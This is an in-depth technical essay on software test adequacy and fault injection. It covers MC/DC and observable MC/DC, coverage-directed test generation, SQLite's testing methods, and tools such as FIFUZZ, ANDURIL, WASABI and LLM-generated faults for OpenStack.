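MC/DC is worth its cost only if the tests that satisfy it find more faults than cheaper tests would. It requires each condition to change its own decision, but a fault shows up only if that change goes on to reach something the test oracle checks. Whalen, Gay and colleagues (2013), in *Observable Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, illustrate the gap with a program of two lines:

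```
expr_1 = in_1 or in_2
out_1 = expr_1 and in_3
```

The program's only output is `out_1`. Suppose the programmer typed "or" in the first line where it should say "and". *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (Gay, Rajan and colleagues, 2016) uses this fault to compare two sets of tests. Each test below gives the values of `in_1`, `in_2` and `in_3` in that order, with T for true and F for false.

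| Set | Test | Output with "or", as typed | Output with "and", as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TFF | false | false |
| A | FTF | false | false |
| A | FFT | false | false |
| A | TTT | true | true |
| B | TFT | true | false |
| B | FTT | true | false |
| B | FFT | false | false |
| B | TFF | false | false |

Both sets satisfy MC/DC for both lines as written, but only set B exposes the fault. In set A, the tests that show the effects of `in_1` and `in_2` on the first line are TFF and FTF. Because `in_3` is false in both, the second line outputs false whatever the first line produces. MC/DC rules out this kind of masking within a decision but not between statements.

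Set A also passes if the programmer makes the opposite mistake and types "and" instead of "or". A coverage tool would then report a gap, because no test of the faulty code shows that `in_3` can change the outcome, but the test that fills the gap, TTF, also passes.

If the two lines are merged into `out_1 = (in_1 or in_2) and in_3`, MC/DC requires tests showing that `in_1` affects the outcome of the whole decision, which it can do only when `in_3` is true. Set A therefore no longer satisfies MC/DC, but set B still does. Splitting a long statement weakens the requirement, which is why an inadequate suite satisfied MC/DC for the split statement in the NASA tutorial.

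To measure how much this matters in real software, Gay, Rajan and colleagues used mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program to check whether its tests detect them. A planted fault might swap "and" for "or", replace one variable with another, or change a constant by 1. Each faulty copy of the program is a mutant, and a test suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test fails on it. No test can kill a mutant that behaves the same as the original program, so the researchers used a model checker to find and exclude these mutants.

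One study compared two equivalent versions of four systems from the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins, one with the logic split into many short statements and one with most of it merged into a few long ones. The largest system had 576 expressions when split and 28 when merged. Full MC/DC required 125% to 1,567% more tests on the merged versions. Test suites generated for the split versions reached only 13% to 68% MC/DC on the merged ones. They also found 18% to 99% fewer faults there than suites generated for the merged versions.

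A developer can therefore make certification cheaper by adding extra variables, but the tests will be worse. Gay, Rajan and colleagues recommend measuring MC/DC on a merged version of the code, even if the team ships a split version. They also warn that modelling tools such as Simulink measured MC/DC one logic gate at a time, which amounts to splitting the code as finely as possible.

### Requiring the effect to reach an output

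Whalen and colleagues proposed a stricter criterion, observable MC/DC, which deals with masking wherever it occurs. Write *P*(*t*) for the output of program *P* on test *t*, and *P*[true/*c*](*t*) for the output when condition *c* is forced to be true and the rest of the program stays the same. For every condition *c*, the suite must contain

- a test *t* for which *P*(*t*) ≠ *P*[true/*c*](*t*), and
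- a test *t* for which *P*(*t*) ≠ *P*[false/*c*](*t*).

In a test of the first kind, *c* was false and the output depended on that. Masking MC/DC applies the same requirement to a single decision, and observable MC/DC extends it to the whole program. In the two-line example, forcing `in_1` to false in test TFF leaves the output unchanged, so that test does not count toward coverage of `in_1`. Test TFT does count, because the same substitution changes the output from true to false.

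Running a second version of the program for every condition would be slow, so Whalen and colleagues instead attach a tag to each condition's value and follow it through the calculation. If one side of an "and" is false, the tags from the other side go no further. A condition gets credit when its tag reaches an output. This method sometimes credits a condition that has no effect on the output. In `if c then out := 0 else out := 0`, the tag for `c` reaches the output even though both branches set `out` to 0.

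Tags also account for delayed effects. Control software usually runs in a loop that reads inputs, calculates and writes outputs, and a wrong value can stay in memory for several cycles before it affects an output. A test can satisfy ordinary MC/DC and end before that happens, but observable MC/DC requires the test to continue until the effect reaches an output.

Whalen and colleagues tried both criteria on the four avionics systems and a microwave oven controller, using 250 mutants of each system. The table gives the median share of mutants killed when the oracle checked only the outputs.

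| System | Split code, MC/DC | Split code, observable MC/DC | Merged code, MC/DC | Merged code, observable MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit display manager, part 1 | 3% | 91% | 82% | 88% |
| Cockpit display manager, part 2 | 77% | 96% | 95% | 97% |
| Flight guidance, lateral | 55% | 95% | 92% | 97% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 41% | 98% | 80% | 96% |
| Microwave oven | 59% | 93% | 73% | 95% |

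The gains range from 2 to 88 percentage points, and observable MC/DC performs about equally well on split and merged code. The largest gain may come partly from the number of tests, since the suites for that system had a median of 236 tests under observable MC/DC and 26 under ordinary MC/DC. Suite size can't be the whole explanation, because on the split lateral guidance system the observable suites were slightly smaller (47 tests against 51) and still killed 95% of the mutants, compared with 55% for the ordinary suites.

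An oracle that checks every internal variable reduces the gains to between 1 and 14 points, because masking can then hide few faults. Such an oracle is rarely practical, because somebody would have to state the correct value of every variable at every step of every test, and the first display system has 569 internal variables.

The main drawback of observable MC/DC is that many of its coverage requirements are impossible to meet. On the split microwave controller, tests could meet 98.9% of the requirements for MC/DC but only 68.9% for observable MC/DC. The lowest figure for observable MC/DC was 57.5%, on a merged system where the figure for ordinary MC/DC was only 64.8%. A model checker can prove that no test exists for the unmet requirements, but engineers who write their tests by hand would have to justify every gap themselves.

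*Ensuring the Observability of Structural Test Obligations*, by Meng, Gay and Whalen, reports a larger experiment that added the same requirement to simpler criteria. On 40 open-source systems, with an oracle that checked only outputs, ordinary MC/DC killed an average of 57% of mutants and observable MC/DC killed 65%. Ordinary branch coverage killed 47%, but observable branch coverage killed 63%, more than ordinary MC/DC. For these systems, making sure that an effect reached the output increased the share of mutants killed more than testing the logic of each decision more thoroughly did. Generating tests for the observable criteria took about 2 to 25 times as long on average, usually adding seconds or minutes.

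### Coverage as a target for test generation

DO-178C calls for engineers to write tests from requirements and measure coverage afterwards. But tools can generate tests that reach a coverage target without anyone reading a requirement, and Gay, Staats and colleagues say it seems inevitable that some developers will use these tools. Their 2015 experiment, reported in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, examined how well those tests find faults.

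The study covered seven systems: the four from Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking with the International Space Station, and two parts of a drug infusion pump, one that manages prescriptions and one that raises alarms. The researchers made 250 mutants of each system. They used a model checker to generate tests for condition coverage, decision coverage, MC/DC and observable MC/DC, then removed redundant tests in 50 ways to get 50 small suites for each criterion. They compared each suite with a suite drawn from 1,000 random tests that had the same total number of steps. They matched suites by steps because random tests tend to be longer.

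These are the median shares of mutants killed with an oracle that checked only outputs:

| System | Generated for MC/DC | Random, same size | Generated for observable MC/DC | Random, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display manager, part 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% | 90.5% | 83.5% |
| Display manager, part 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% |
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8% | 93.4% | 95.3% | 90.1% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3% | 78.2% | 97.5% | 77.4% |
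| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 2.0% |
| Infusion pump, prescriptions | 31.6% | 11.3% | 43.3% | 12.1% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% | 58.3% | 15.4% |

On the four avionics systems, random tests beat the tests generated for MC/DC every time, and they also beat those generated for condition and decision coverage. The generated suites found between 2.6% and 59.2% fewer faults. (The paper's introduction gives 40.6% as the maximum, but its detailed results include the higher figure.)

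Gay, Staats and colleagues blame masking and the way the generator works. The generator does just enough to meet each coverage requirement, so its tests typically last one or two steps, change a few inputs and leave the rest at false or zero. Random tests last up to ten steps and vary all the inputs, which gives a wrong value more chances to reach an output. The researchers see this as a weakness of the generator rather than a strength of random testing.

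The other three systems gave the opposite result. They are a better guide to rare branches because large parts of their behaviour begin only after a particular sequence of inputs, which random tests almost never produce. On the docking system, 1,000 random tests met less than half of the MC/DC requirements and killed 2% of the mutants (copies of the program with planted faults). Tests aimed at coverage killed about twelve times as many, but still missed more than three-quarters of them. Testers therefore need a way to target rarely executed code, and tests that reach it can still miss most of its faults.

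Coverage was more dependable as a supplement to random testing. When the researchers kept only the random tests that added coverage, the suites for the avionics systems found up to 13.1% more faults than random suites of the same size. The gain for ordinary MC/DC was smaller, at most 6.8% with an output-only oracle. The method made little difference on the docking and infusion systems because the random tests had never achieved the coverage.

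### Faults in code that nobody wrote

Mutants are small mistakes in existing code, but real faults are often of other kinds. The infusion pump's developers had corrected ten real faults, seven in the prescription program and three in the alarm program. Most were faults of omission, where the developers had forgotten a feature or the specification had left an outcome unclear. For example, the prescription program could not handle simultaneous requests to start and cancel an infusion, and the alarm program did not check that the pump was treating a patient before it raised alarms about treatment.

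On these faults, tests generated for MC/DC no longer did better than random tests. In the prescription program, with an output-only oracle, 1.8% of the MC/DC tests failed, compared with 27.3% of the random tests. Under observable MC/DC, 40.4% of the generated tests failed, compared with 30.3% of the random ones. But in the alarm program, random tests did much better than those generated for observable MC/DC.

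Failing tests were a crude measure of fault detection, because each program contained all its faults at once and nobody could tell which one had made a test fail. One fault in the alarm program made it ignore any alarm condition already present at start-up. Random inputs triggered that fault in almost every test, so a suite could score very well by finding it repeatedly.

A coverage criterion sets goals only for code that exists, so it cannot require a test for a missing check. In Cloudflare's outage of December 2025, the faulty decision checked whether a rule's action was "execute". Ordinary traffic made that condition both true and false, so a test suite could have achieved full MC/DC without including an "execute" rule whose object was missing.

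Stronger criteria would probably not have helped. Flipping the condition's value changes how the firewall treats a request, so ordinary tests would also have satisfied observable MC/DC. Mutation testing might even have produced the same crash. A mutant that treats every rule as an "execute" rule would try to read a missing `rule.execute` object at the first "block" rule. The tests would then fail, and the report would list the mutant as killed, which counts in the suite's favour. An engineer reading that report would not learn that the original code could crash in the same way.

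Tests written from requirements can reveal omissions, and varied inputs can help reveal them too. Tests that set every input at random will sometimes send "start" and "cancel" together, while a generator that leaves unneeded inputs at false will do so only when a test needs both.

### Coverage percentages and the size of the suite

Most teams measure the coverage of a suite they already have, rather than generating tests to satisfy a criterion, and want to know how much they can infer about the suite from the percentage. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied this in five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew random suites from the tests each program's developers had written, with 1,000 suites of each fixed size and sizes ranging from 3 to 3,000 tests. They then measured coverage and the share of mutants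 killed for all 31,000 suites.

They compared coverage with mutants killed using Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 if both measures rank the suites in the same order and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Across suites of all sizes, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95. But larger suites cover more code and also kill more mutants, and among suites of equal size the correlation was generally low to moderate. For the date library Joda Time, it dropped from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85.

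The type of coverage made little difference, because test suites that ranked high on one type also ranked high on the others. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that a coverage percentage is a poor target, and that the MC/DC requirement in aviation may increase expense without improving quality.

Their evidence for the conclusion about aviation is weak. They did not measure MC/DC. Their strictest measure, which they call modified condition coverage, requires every combination of conditions. Even the developers' complete suites reached only 9% to 70% of it. Some earlier studies found that coverage begins to predict fault detection only at very high levels, which these suites rarely reached.

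The study's treatment of mutants matters even more for rare branches. The researchers left out any mutant that a program's complete test suite failed to kill, because they assumed it was harmless. No test can kill a mutant in code that it never runs, so the study excluded every fault in branches that the developers' tests had missed, and those are the faults that coverage reports are most useful for finding.

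At the same conference, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*, reported nearly the opposite. They compared suites from many open-source projects because a developer normally has one suite to judge, not a thousand. Coverage predicted how many mutants a suite would kill, and statement coverage predicted it best, ahead of branch and path coverage. Adding suite size did not improve the prediction. Inozemtseva and Holmes replied that size and coverage overlap so much that this kind of analysis may be unable to separate their effects.

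Holmes later joined Chen, Gopinath and five others in rejecting the fixed-size method, in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). They argue that nobody writes tests by choosing a number and then picking that many at random. They also point out that size and coverage rise together, so holding size fixed necessarily weakens the correlation between coverage and faults found.

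A further objection concerns studies that ask whether a suite finds one particular real fault. The answer is yes or no, and a correlation between a yes-or-no result and a normally distributed quantity cannot reach 1. If a proportion *p* of the suites find the fault, the highest possible correlation is

*r*<sub>max</sub> = exp(−*z*²/2) / √(2π*p*(1 − *p*))

where *z* is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *p*. The maximum is about 0.8 when *p* is one-half and 0.58 when *p* is 0.1 or 0.9. For one fault in the Closure compiler, 23 of the 6,068 available tests could expose it. A random tenth of the tests includes at least one of the 23 with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>23</sup>, or about 0.91, so nearly every suite of that size finds the fault and the correlation cannot exceed 0.56. A reader who applied the usual labels would call even a perfect relationship moderate.

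This limit undermines a 2018 study by Papadakis and colleagues, which applied the fixed-size method to real faults. The limit does not apply directly to the 2014 result, which counted killed mutants, but the other two objections do. Chen and colleagues also recount evidence that mutants are a fair substitute for real faults. Just and colleagues studied 357 real faults in five Java programs and found a moderate to strong correlation between killing mutants and detecting the real faults. This correlation was stronger than the one between statement coverage and detecting real faults, and it persisted when they controlled for coverage.

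Everyone in this dispute agrees that low coverage reveals untested code, but they disagree about what high coverage adds. On that point, the avionics experiments are probably better evidence for MC/DC than the Java studies, because they used test suites at or near full coverage on the kind of program that DO-178C governs.

### How SQLite uses coverage

SQLite is a database library built into other programs. Its developers are unusual in applying MC/DC, an avionics criterion, to general-purpose software. According to their account, *How SQLite Is Tested* (2026), the library has about 156,000 lines of code and 590 times as much test code, and one set of tests achieves 100% branch coverage and 100% MC/DC on the library's core.

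Full branch coverage conflicts with defensive programming. A careful programmer checks for situations that should be impossible, and no test can make such a check succeed. Deleting the checks would raise the coverage figure and weaken the program. SQLite's developers keep them, but wrap each one in a macro, a piece of text that the compiler replaces before it translates the program. `ALWAYS(X)` marks a condition that should always be true and `NEVER(X)` one that should always be false. Each macro has three definitions:

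- In the released library, the condition works normally.
- In most testing, the program stops with an error if the condition has the unexpected value.
- During coverage measurement, the condition becomes a constant, so the compiler produces no branch and there is nothing to cover.

The developers run the tests under all three definitions and expect identical results. "100%" coverage therefore means coverage of every branch they believe can run. No test runs the code behind a `NEVER` check, which may be the rarest branch in the program, unless the developers are wrong that it can't run.

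Another macro, `testcase()`, adds coverage requirements beyond those set by the code's own conditions. Before the line `if( a>b && c!=25 )`, a developer can write `testcase( a==b )` and `testcase( a==b+1 )`, and the coverage report then shows whether tests tried values on both sides of the boundary. This addresses MC/DC's weakness with numeric comparisons. SQLite's source uses the macro 1,184 times.

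The developers measure branches in the compiled machine code and consider this very nearly the same as MC/DC, because C evaluates a decision one condition at a time. The two can differ, even in the merged example from the start of this section. Tests TFT, FTF and FFT take every branch of `(in_1 or in_2) and in_3` both ways, yet all three would pass if the programmer had left out `in_2`. MC/DC also requires FTT, which would fail.

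Mutation testing can close that gap. A script changes each branch instruction in SQLite's machine code in turn, so that the program either always jumps or never does, and then checks that the tests fail. This is close to a brute-force check of observable MC/DC, applied to branch instructions instead of conditions. If the tests still pass, they may be inadequate, or the branch may be useless and the developers can delete it.

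Some branches in SQLite only make it faster. One is in a hash function that speeds up table-name lookups. If a mutation makes the function return zero for every name, SQLite still gives correct answers, only a little more slowly. The developers have to decide by hand which surviving mutations are harmless and mark those branches with comments that tell the mutation script to skip them.

Fuzzers, which test a program with masses of mutated inputs, found many problems in SQLite for a while, although the project had long concentrated on full MC/DC. American Fuzzy Lop, which appeared in 2014, was the first practical fuzzer to guide this process by tracking which paths an input takes through the program. It keeps any input that makes the program do something new and mutates it further. Most of the problems it found in SQLite were internal checks that failed in obscure circumstances, but it also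 found crashes and a few wrong answers.

SQLite's developers describe MC/DC and fuzzing as being in tension. MC/DC discourages defensive code, because an unreachable branch lowers the measured coverage. Without defensive code, a malicious input is more likely to reach a path that causes problems. In their experience, MC/DC makes code robust in normal use, while fuzzing makes it robust against attack. They still maintain full MC/DC, but they now use most of their testing computers' time for fuzzing, and their own fuzzer checks about 500 million cases a day. Fuzzing also has an oracle problem, since most fuzzers detect only crashes and similar obvious failures. The researcher Manuel Rigger used fuzzers that also detect incorrect results, and found many cases where SQLite returned a wrong answer.

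SQLite's developers defend coverage as a check on the tests, not on the program. They argue that a coverage run cannot test the product because the compiler generates different code when it adds coverage counters. They use the run to confirm that the suite reaches every branch, then recompile SQLite with its normal settings and run the tests again. Any difference between the two sets of results points to a bug in SQLite or in the compiler, and they have found bugs in all three major compilers they use.

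On this view, coverage is still worth measuring despite the poor results of tests generated to achieve it, but developers should write tests for some other purpose and use coverage to find what those tests missed. SQLite's developers also value the suite because it protects them when they change the code. If a fuzzer finds a problem, they can fix it quickly with little risk of breaking something else. They call the work laborious and doubt that it would be worthwhile for a typical application.

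## Making errors happen on purpose to test exception paths

A coverage report can show that no test has run an error handler, but someone still has to write a test that does. Changing the inputs often doesn't help, because many errors come from the program's surroundings, such as a memory shortage or a lost connection. Jiang, Bai and colleagues, in *Fuzzing Error Handling Code using Context-Sensitive Software Fault Injection*, examined about 6,200 places where nine widely used C programs can detect an error. At 42% of them, the error came from the surroundings rather than the input. They also reviewed 393 published vulnerabilities that fuzzers had found. Faulty error handling caused 121 of these, but only 11 of the 121 involved an error from the surroundings.

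Fault injection makes an operation fail on purpose so that its error handler runs. The "fault" is usually a failed operation, not a defect in the code. If a disk write fails once in 100,000 runs, injecting the failure raises the chance of reaching the handler from 0.00001 to 1. It doesn't change the chance that a defect in the handler, once executed, corrupts the program's state, or that the corruption leads to a failure the test oracle detects.

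### SQLite's failure loops

The simplest algorithm makes every operation fail in turn. SQLite lets an application replace the function that supplies it with memory, and its developers' tests supply a version that fails after a set number of requests. In outline, the test works like this:

```
for each mode in (fail once, keep failing):
    n = 1
    repeat
        set the nth memory request to fail
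        run the database operation
        check that SQLite handled the failure correctly
        n = n + 1
    until a run finishes without reaching a simulated failure
```

An operation that requests memory three times takes four runs in each mode. The first three each hit a failure, and the fourth finishes cleanly and ends the loop. The tester doesn't need to know in advance how many requests the operation makes or where they are in the code.

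In the mode where only one request fails, the handler can still get memory for its own work, such as building an error message, whereas in the mode where every later request fails too, it must work without new memory, as it would on a machine that has really run out. SQLite's developers say that memory requests never fail in practice on servers and workstations, but fail very often on the small embedded devices where SQLite is also common.

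The same loop tests input and output errors. The developers replace the layer SQLite uses to access files with one that fails after a set number of operations, simulating a full disk or an offline network drive. They then turn off the simulated errors and use `integrity_check`, a SQLite command that looks for database corruption, as the test oracle.

Crashes have to be simulated in their own way, since repeatedly cutting the power to a real computer thousands of times is impractical. In one version, the test starts a second process that performs a database operation and crashes at a random moment during a write. An operating system may hold writes in memory and send them to the disk in a different order, so the test also shuffles and damages the writes that SQLite had not yet forced to disk. The original process then opens the database and checks that each change either finished completely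 or left no trace.

The other version runs on embedded systems that cannot start a second process. It keeps the files in memory and takes a snapshot after a set number of file operations. When the database operation being tested finishes, the test restores the snapshot, adds random damage of the kind a power cut causes, and opens the database. It repeats this several times with different damage, then moves the snapshot one file operation later.

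The developers also combine failures, for example by making a memory request fail while SQLite is recovering from an earlier crash. Recovery code is itself an exception path, so a handler inside it runs even more rarely. On every test run, they also check that SQLite has released all the memory, files, threads and locks that it took. This check catches a handler that returns the right error code but does not release memory.

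Stored data can be wrong even when every operation succeeds. SQLite's developers therefore build a valid database file, change some of its bytes and test whether SQLite reports the corruption without crashing. A similar test of Google's Service Control, blanking each field of a policy in turn, would probably have exposed the bug that crashed it in June 2025.

### The cost of combining failures

If an operation makes 200 calls that can fail, the loop needs 200 runs with a failure in each mode, plus a clean run to finish. Testing every pair of failures takes far more:

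200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 runs

Testing every set of three failures among the 200 calls takes 1,313,400 runs. At one second per run, the single failures take a little over three minutes, the pairs five and a half hours, and the triples 15 days. These figures assume that the same 200 calls occur in every run, but a failure usually sends the program down another path, with other calls that can fail.

The keep-failing mode tests 199 of the larger combinations with little effort. Symbolic execution can reduce the number further by treating the outcome of a system call as an unknown. Some evidence also suggests that single failures expose most of the bugs. Of 46 error-handling bugs that Jiang and colleagues found by injection, 42 needed only one failure. *Efficient Reproduction of Fault-Induced Failures in Distributed Systems with Feedback-Driven Fault Injection* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines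 50 reported failures drawn at random from five distributed systems. External faults triggered 41 of them, and a single fault was enough in 39 of those.

Both figures may be too favourable to single-failure testing. Jiang and colleagues' tool starts with single failures and adds others gradually, so it had less chance to find bugs that need two. Pan and colleagues relied on public reports, and developers may be less likely to diagnose a failure with several causes. Still, a team with limited time should probably test all the single failures before any pairs.

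### Choosing failures by calling context

Even single failures become expensive in a program that requests memory millions of times. An obvious economy is to pick a line of source code and make it fail whenever it runs, but this can hide bugs. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program like this one, in which `malloc` requests memory and `free` gives it back:

```c
void FuncP(arg) {
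  z = malloc(...);
  if (!z) { free(arg); exit(-1); }
}
void FuncA(x) { FuncP(x); }
void FuncB(y) { free(y); FuncP(y); }
```

The main program calls `FuncA` and then `FuncB`. If the `malloc` in `FuncP` always fails, the program exits during `FuncA`, before calling `FuncB`. If it fails only when `FuncB` is the caller, the handler frees `y` a second time, an error that can corrupt memory and sometimes let attackers exploit the program.

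SQLite's loop would find this bug, because it counts requests as they happen and would eventually fail the one made through `FuncB`. Jiang and colleagues' tool, FIFUZZ (2020), reaches the same bug without testing each occurrence separately. It identifies an "error point" by its line of code and the chain of function calls that led there. A plan for one run is a list of error points, each marked 0 (let it work) or 1 (make it fail). FIFUZZ first runs the program with every point at 0, then tries plans with a single 1. When a plan reaches new code, FIFUZZ keeps it and changes one mark at a time to make more plans. It also mutates the program's inputs, as an ordinary fuzzer does.

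On nine programs, including the text editor Vim and the cryptography library OpenSSL, FIFUZZ found 50 bugs, and developers had confirmed 32 of them when the paper appeared. All but four were in error handling. A version that ignored calling context found only 9, all among the 50. The comparison somewhat favours FIFUZZ, because some of its bugs were found only with a memory checker, which the simpler version ran without. In a separate test on five programs from the Binutils toolset, FIFUZZ found 14 bugs, while four ordinary fuzzers found two or three each.

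The 46 error-handling bugs came from 18 places in the code. Most often, the function where the failure happened handled it correctly, but a function further up the call chain did not. In the parser generator Bison, for example, one function correctly returned an empty result when it ran out of memory, but its callers stored the result and used it later. That single memory request accounted for four bugs. A coverage report would have marked its handler as tested after the first failure.

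*HuntFUZZ* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has since added clustering to this kind of search to use the correlation between the paths that lead to different error points.

### Using feedback to reproduce a known failure

Developers investigating an outage may have a workload that should reproduce the failure, but the failure recurs only if a particular operation breaks at a particular moment. Pan and colleagues built a tool called ANDURIL to find that operation.

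In one case, servers at a site running HBase, a distributed database, had hung for several hours. The test workload reached more than 1,000 places in the code that could raise an exception, more than 208,000 times in total. The place responsible for the hang ran over 1,000 times, but throwing an exception there could reproduce the hang on only two of those runs. HBase's developers had taken 19 days to work out the cause.

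ANDURIL starts from the log of the original failure. It analyses the program's code to build a graph that links each relevant log message to the operations whose failure could lead to it. Each candidate operation *i* then gets a score:

*F*<sub>*i*</sub> = min<sub>*k*</sub> (*L*<sub>*i*,*k*</sub> + *I*<sub>*k*</sub>)

*L*<sub>*i*,*k*</sub> is the distance in the graph from operation *i* to message *k*, and *I*<sub>*k*</sub> is a penalty on that message. ANDURIL tries the operation with the lowest score first. Among that operation's many occurrences, it prefers those closest in time to the message.

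ANDURIL makes the operation fail, runs the workload, and checks the result with a user-written oracle, such as "this thread is stuck in this function". If the original failure does not recur, ANDURIL uses the new log to adjust the penalties and recalculate the scores. The reasoning is that failures with similar effects tend to produce the same log messages, so an injection that produces a message without reproducing the outage is evidence against other operations linked to that message. ANDURIL can then move those operations down the list without testing them. In the HBase case, the responsible code location initially ranked below 130th, and ANDURIL reproduced the hang on its 18th attempt, after 93 minutes.

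Pan and colleagues used ANDURIL to reproduce all 22 of the real failures they tested. Reproducing a failure took a median of 11 attempts and 8 minutes, and the slowest case took 281 attempts and more than seven hours. In the six original bug reports that recorded how long developers needed to reproduce the failure by hand, the median was 136 hours. When the researchers removed the feedback and tried the candidates exhaustively, they reproduced only six failures, with a limit of 24 hours for each. Two existing fault-injection tools reproduced four and three, although they were designed to find new bugs rather than reproduce old ones.

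For five of the 22, ANDURIL also led to a root cause the developers had missed, and in four of these the original fix did not work. In three, the problem was still in the latest version.

ANDURIL cannot reproduce a failure that needs two independent faults, or one that comes from a delay or an error code instead of an exception. It also needs a workload that reaches the right code and an informative log.

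### Reusing existing tests, and testing retries

Writing a workload for each handler is laborious, but most projects already have thousands of tests that exercise the program in realistic situations. In *Amplifying Tests to Validate Exception Handling Code*, Zhang and Elbaum (2012) proposed rerunning those tests with a stand-in for an external resource, such as a network service. The stand-in either works or raises an exception on each call, following a fixed pattern. If a test calls the resource five times, there are 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, patterns, few enough to try them all. Their examples include a barcode scanner, an internet phone program and a password keeper that synchronises through the cloud, which depend on resources that often fail in everyday use but seldom during development. The approach also suits the tools that an AI agent calls.

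Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024), in *If At First You Don’t Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, applied the same idea to error-handling code that retries failed operations. They first studied 70 retry bugs in widely used Java systems. In 36% the program made the wrong decision about whether to retry, in 33% it retried too quickly or without limit, and in 31% it carried out the retry wrongly, for instance by leaving behind files from the first attempt. Only 0.1% to 0.5% of these systems' tests were about retrying, and most of those checked just that an exception reached the right handler.

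Their toolkit, WASABI, first has to find the retry code. This is difficult because 45% of the retries in the study were not simple loops. Some put a failed task back in a queue, and others returned to an earlier state. WASABI therefore combines CodeQL, a conventional code-analysis program, with the language model GPT-4, which reads each file and answers questions about it. GPT-4 recognised retries that CodeQL could not, but it missed 100 loops in files that averaged nearly twice the length of those where it succeeded.

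WASABI then runs existing tests and makes the retried operation fail either once or 100 times. After a single failure the retry succeeds, so the test can show whether the program continues correctly. A hundred failures exceed any sensible retry limit and show whether the program has one. WASABI tests each retry location in only one existing test, which reduced the number of runs for Hadoop Common from 9,156 to 54.

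Ordinary test oracles help little here, since a program that retries forever may never give a wrong answer. WASABI adds three oracles, which report a bug if the program is still retrying after 100 failures or 15 minutes, if it doesn't pause between attempts, or if the test ends with a different exception from the one injected. In about 90% of the crashes during testing, the test had raised the injected exception again. That is usually correct once the retries run out, so the third oracle ignores it. One bug it caught was in HDFS, where a network error arrived before the program had finished setting up its data, and the handler crashed when it tried to write those data to the log.

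WASABI also looks for bugs without running anything. GPT-4 reads the code for missing limits and pauses, and CodeQL looks for exceptions that a program retries in most places but not in all. Across eight systems, the three methods gave these results:

| Method | Reports | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests with injected exceptions | 63 | 42 |
| GPT-4 reading the source code | 139 | 79 |
| CodeQL looking for inconsistent retries | 9 | 8 |

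Injection and GPT-4 together produced 191 distinct reports, which included 109 real bugs, 20 of them found by both methods. Injection missed many bugs because no existing test reached the retry code. GPT-4 found more bugs but raised more false alarms, partly because it processed one file at a time and missed pauses in other files. Using GPT-4 cost about $8 per system.

The pause oracle is lenient. It accepts any pause, even a fixed one, although Google's Service Control needed random, increasing ones.

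### Correct recovery and realistic failures

Injecting a failure makes it nearly certain that the handler runs. The test still needs an oracle to check that the handler restores a correct state, and the tester has to choose a failure that could happen in reality. A coverage report marks the handler as covered even if it loses data or the injected failure was impossible.

FIFUZZ's oracles detect crashes, failed internal checks and misuse of memory, so a handler that silently discards a customer's order would pass. SQLite's `integrity_check` is stronger, but a well-formed database can still contain the wrong values. The crash tests partly fill that gap by verifying that each change either finished or left no trace. Few programs have such a clear rule, so for most, somebody has to decide what state is correct after a failure. This was also the weak point in many of the catastrophic failures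 Yuan and colleagues studied.

To find realistic places to inject errors, FIFUZZ searches for calls that return a pointer or an integer and whose result the program compares with null or zero. It selected 9,795 calls in the nine programs, but only 1,822 of them (18.6%) could realistically fail. For example, programs often check whether `strcmp`, which compares two strings, returns zero, but `strcmp` cannot fail, so injecting an error there would produce false alarms. One master's student took two hours to separate the real error functions from the others.

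That sorting shows only whether a function can ever fail. A particular call may still be safe because the program has already checked the input. Injected failures can also differ from real ones. FIFUZZ skips the call and returns an error value, whereas a real disk write may fail after saving half the data. SQLite's crash tests imitate that kind of partial result, which is probably why they are so much more elaborate than its memory tests.

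Unlikely failures can still be harmful. Most of the bugs that FIFUZZ found occur only when the computer runs out of memory, which an attacker may be able to cause deliberately. For a program exposed to attack, whether someone could cause a failure is a better measure of realism than how often it happens by itself.

### Faults written by language models

Testers can also inject defects into a program's source code to see how the rest of the system handles a bug that testing missed. This resembles mutation testing, but its purpose is to judge the system rather than the tests. The usual tools apply hand-written rules, such as removing a call or returning a wrong value. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares one such tool, ProFIPy, with two language models on OpenStack, a collection of programs for running a cloud service.

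The models were DeepSeek-Coder (2023) and Qwen2.5-Coder (2024). The researchers trained them further on 5,007 real Python bugs that had escaped testing, then asked them to put one realistic fault into each function. They installed 122 faulty versions, one at a time, in Nova, which manages virtual machines, or Cinder, which manages storage volumes. They ran the same workload on each version, which started a virtual machine, attached a storage volume, wrote to the volume and read from it, restarted the machine and deleted everything.

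The researchers used four oracles. They recorded error responses to the user, tested directly whether the machine and its storage worked, searched the logs for warnings, and measured coverage to see whether the faulty code had run at all. All three methods produced usable faults in the same 37 functions, 20 of them in Nova:

| Result | ProFIPy | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code ran (of 37) | 34 | 36 | 37 |
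| An oracle detected a failure (of 37) | 19 | 18 | 22 |
| Nova service crashed at start-up (of 20) | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Nova reported success but the result was unusable (of 20) | 7 | 2 | 4 |

The models' faults were about as likely to cause a failure as the rule-based ones, but the kinds of failure differed. The models tended to rewrite more of a function, which often stopped the service from starting. ProFIPy's small changes more often let the program continue with bad data, which then spread to other components. The comparison covered only 20 functions, so chance could account for some of the difference, and De Rosa and colleagues treat it as descriptive.

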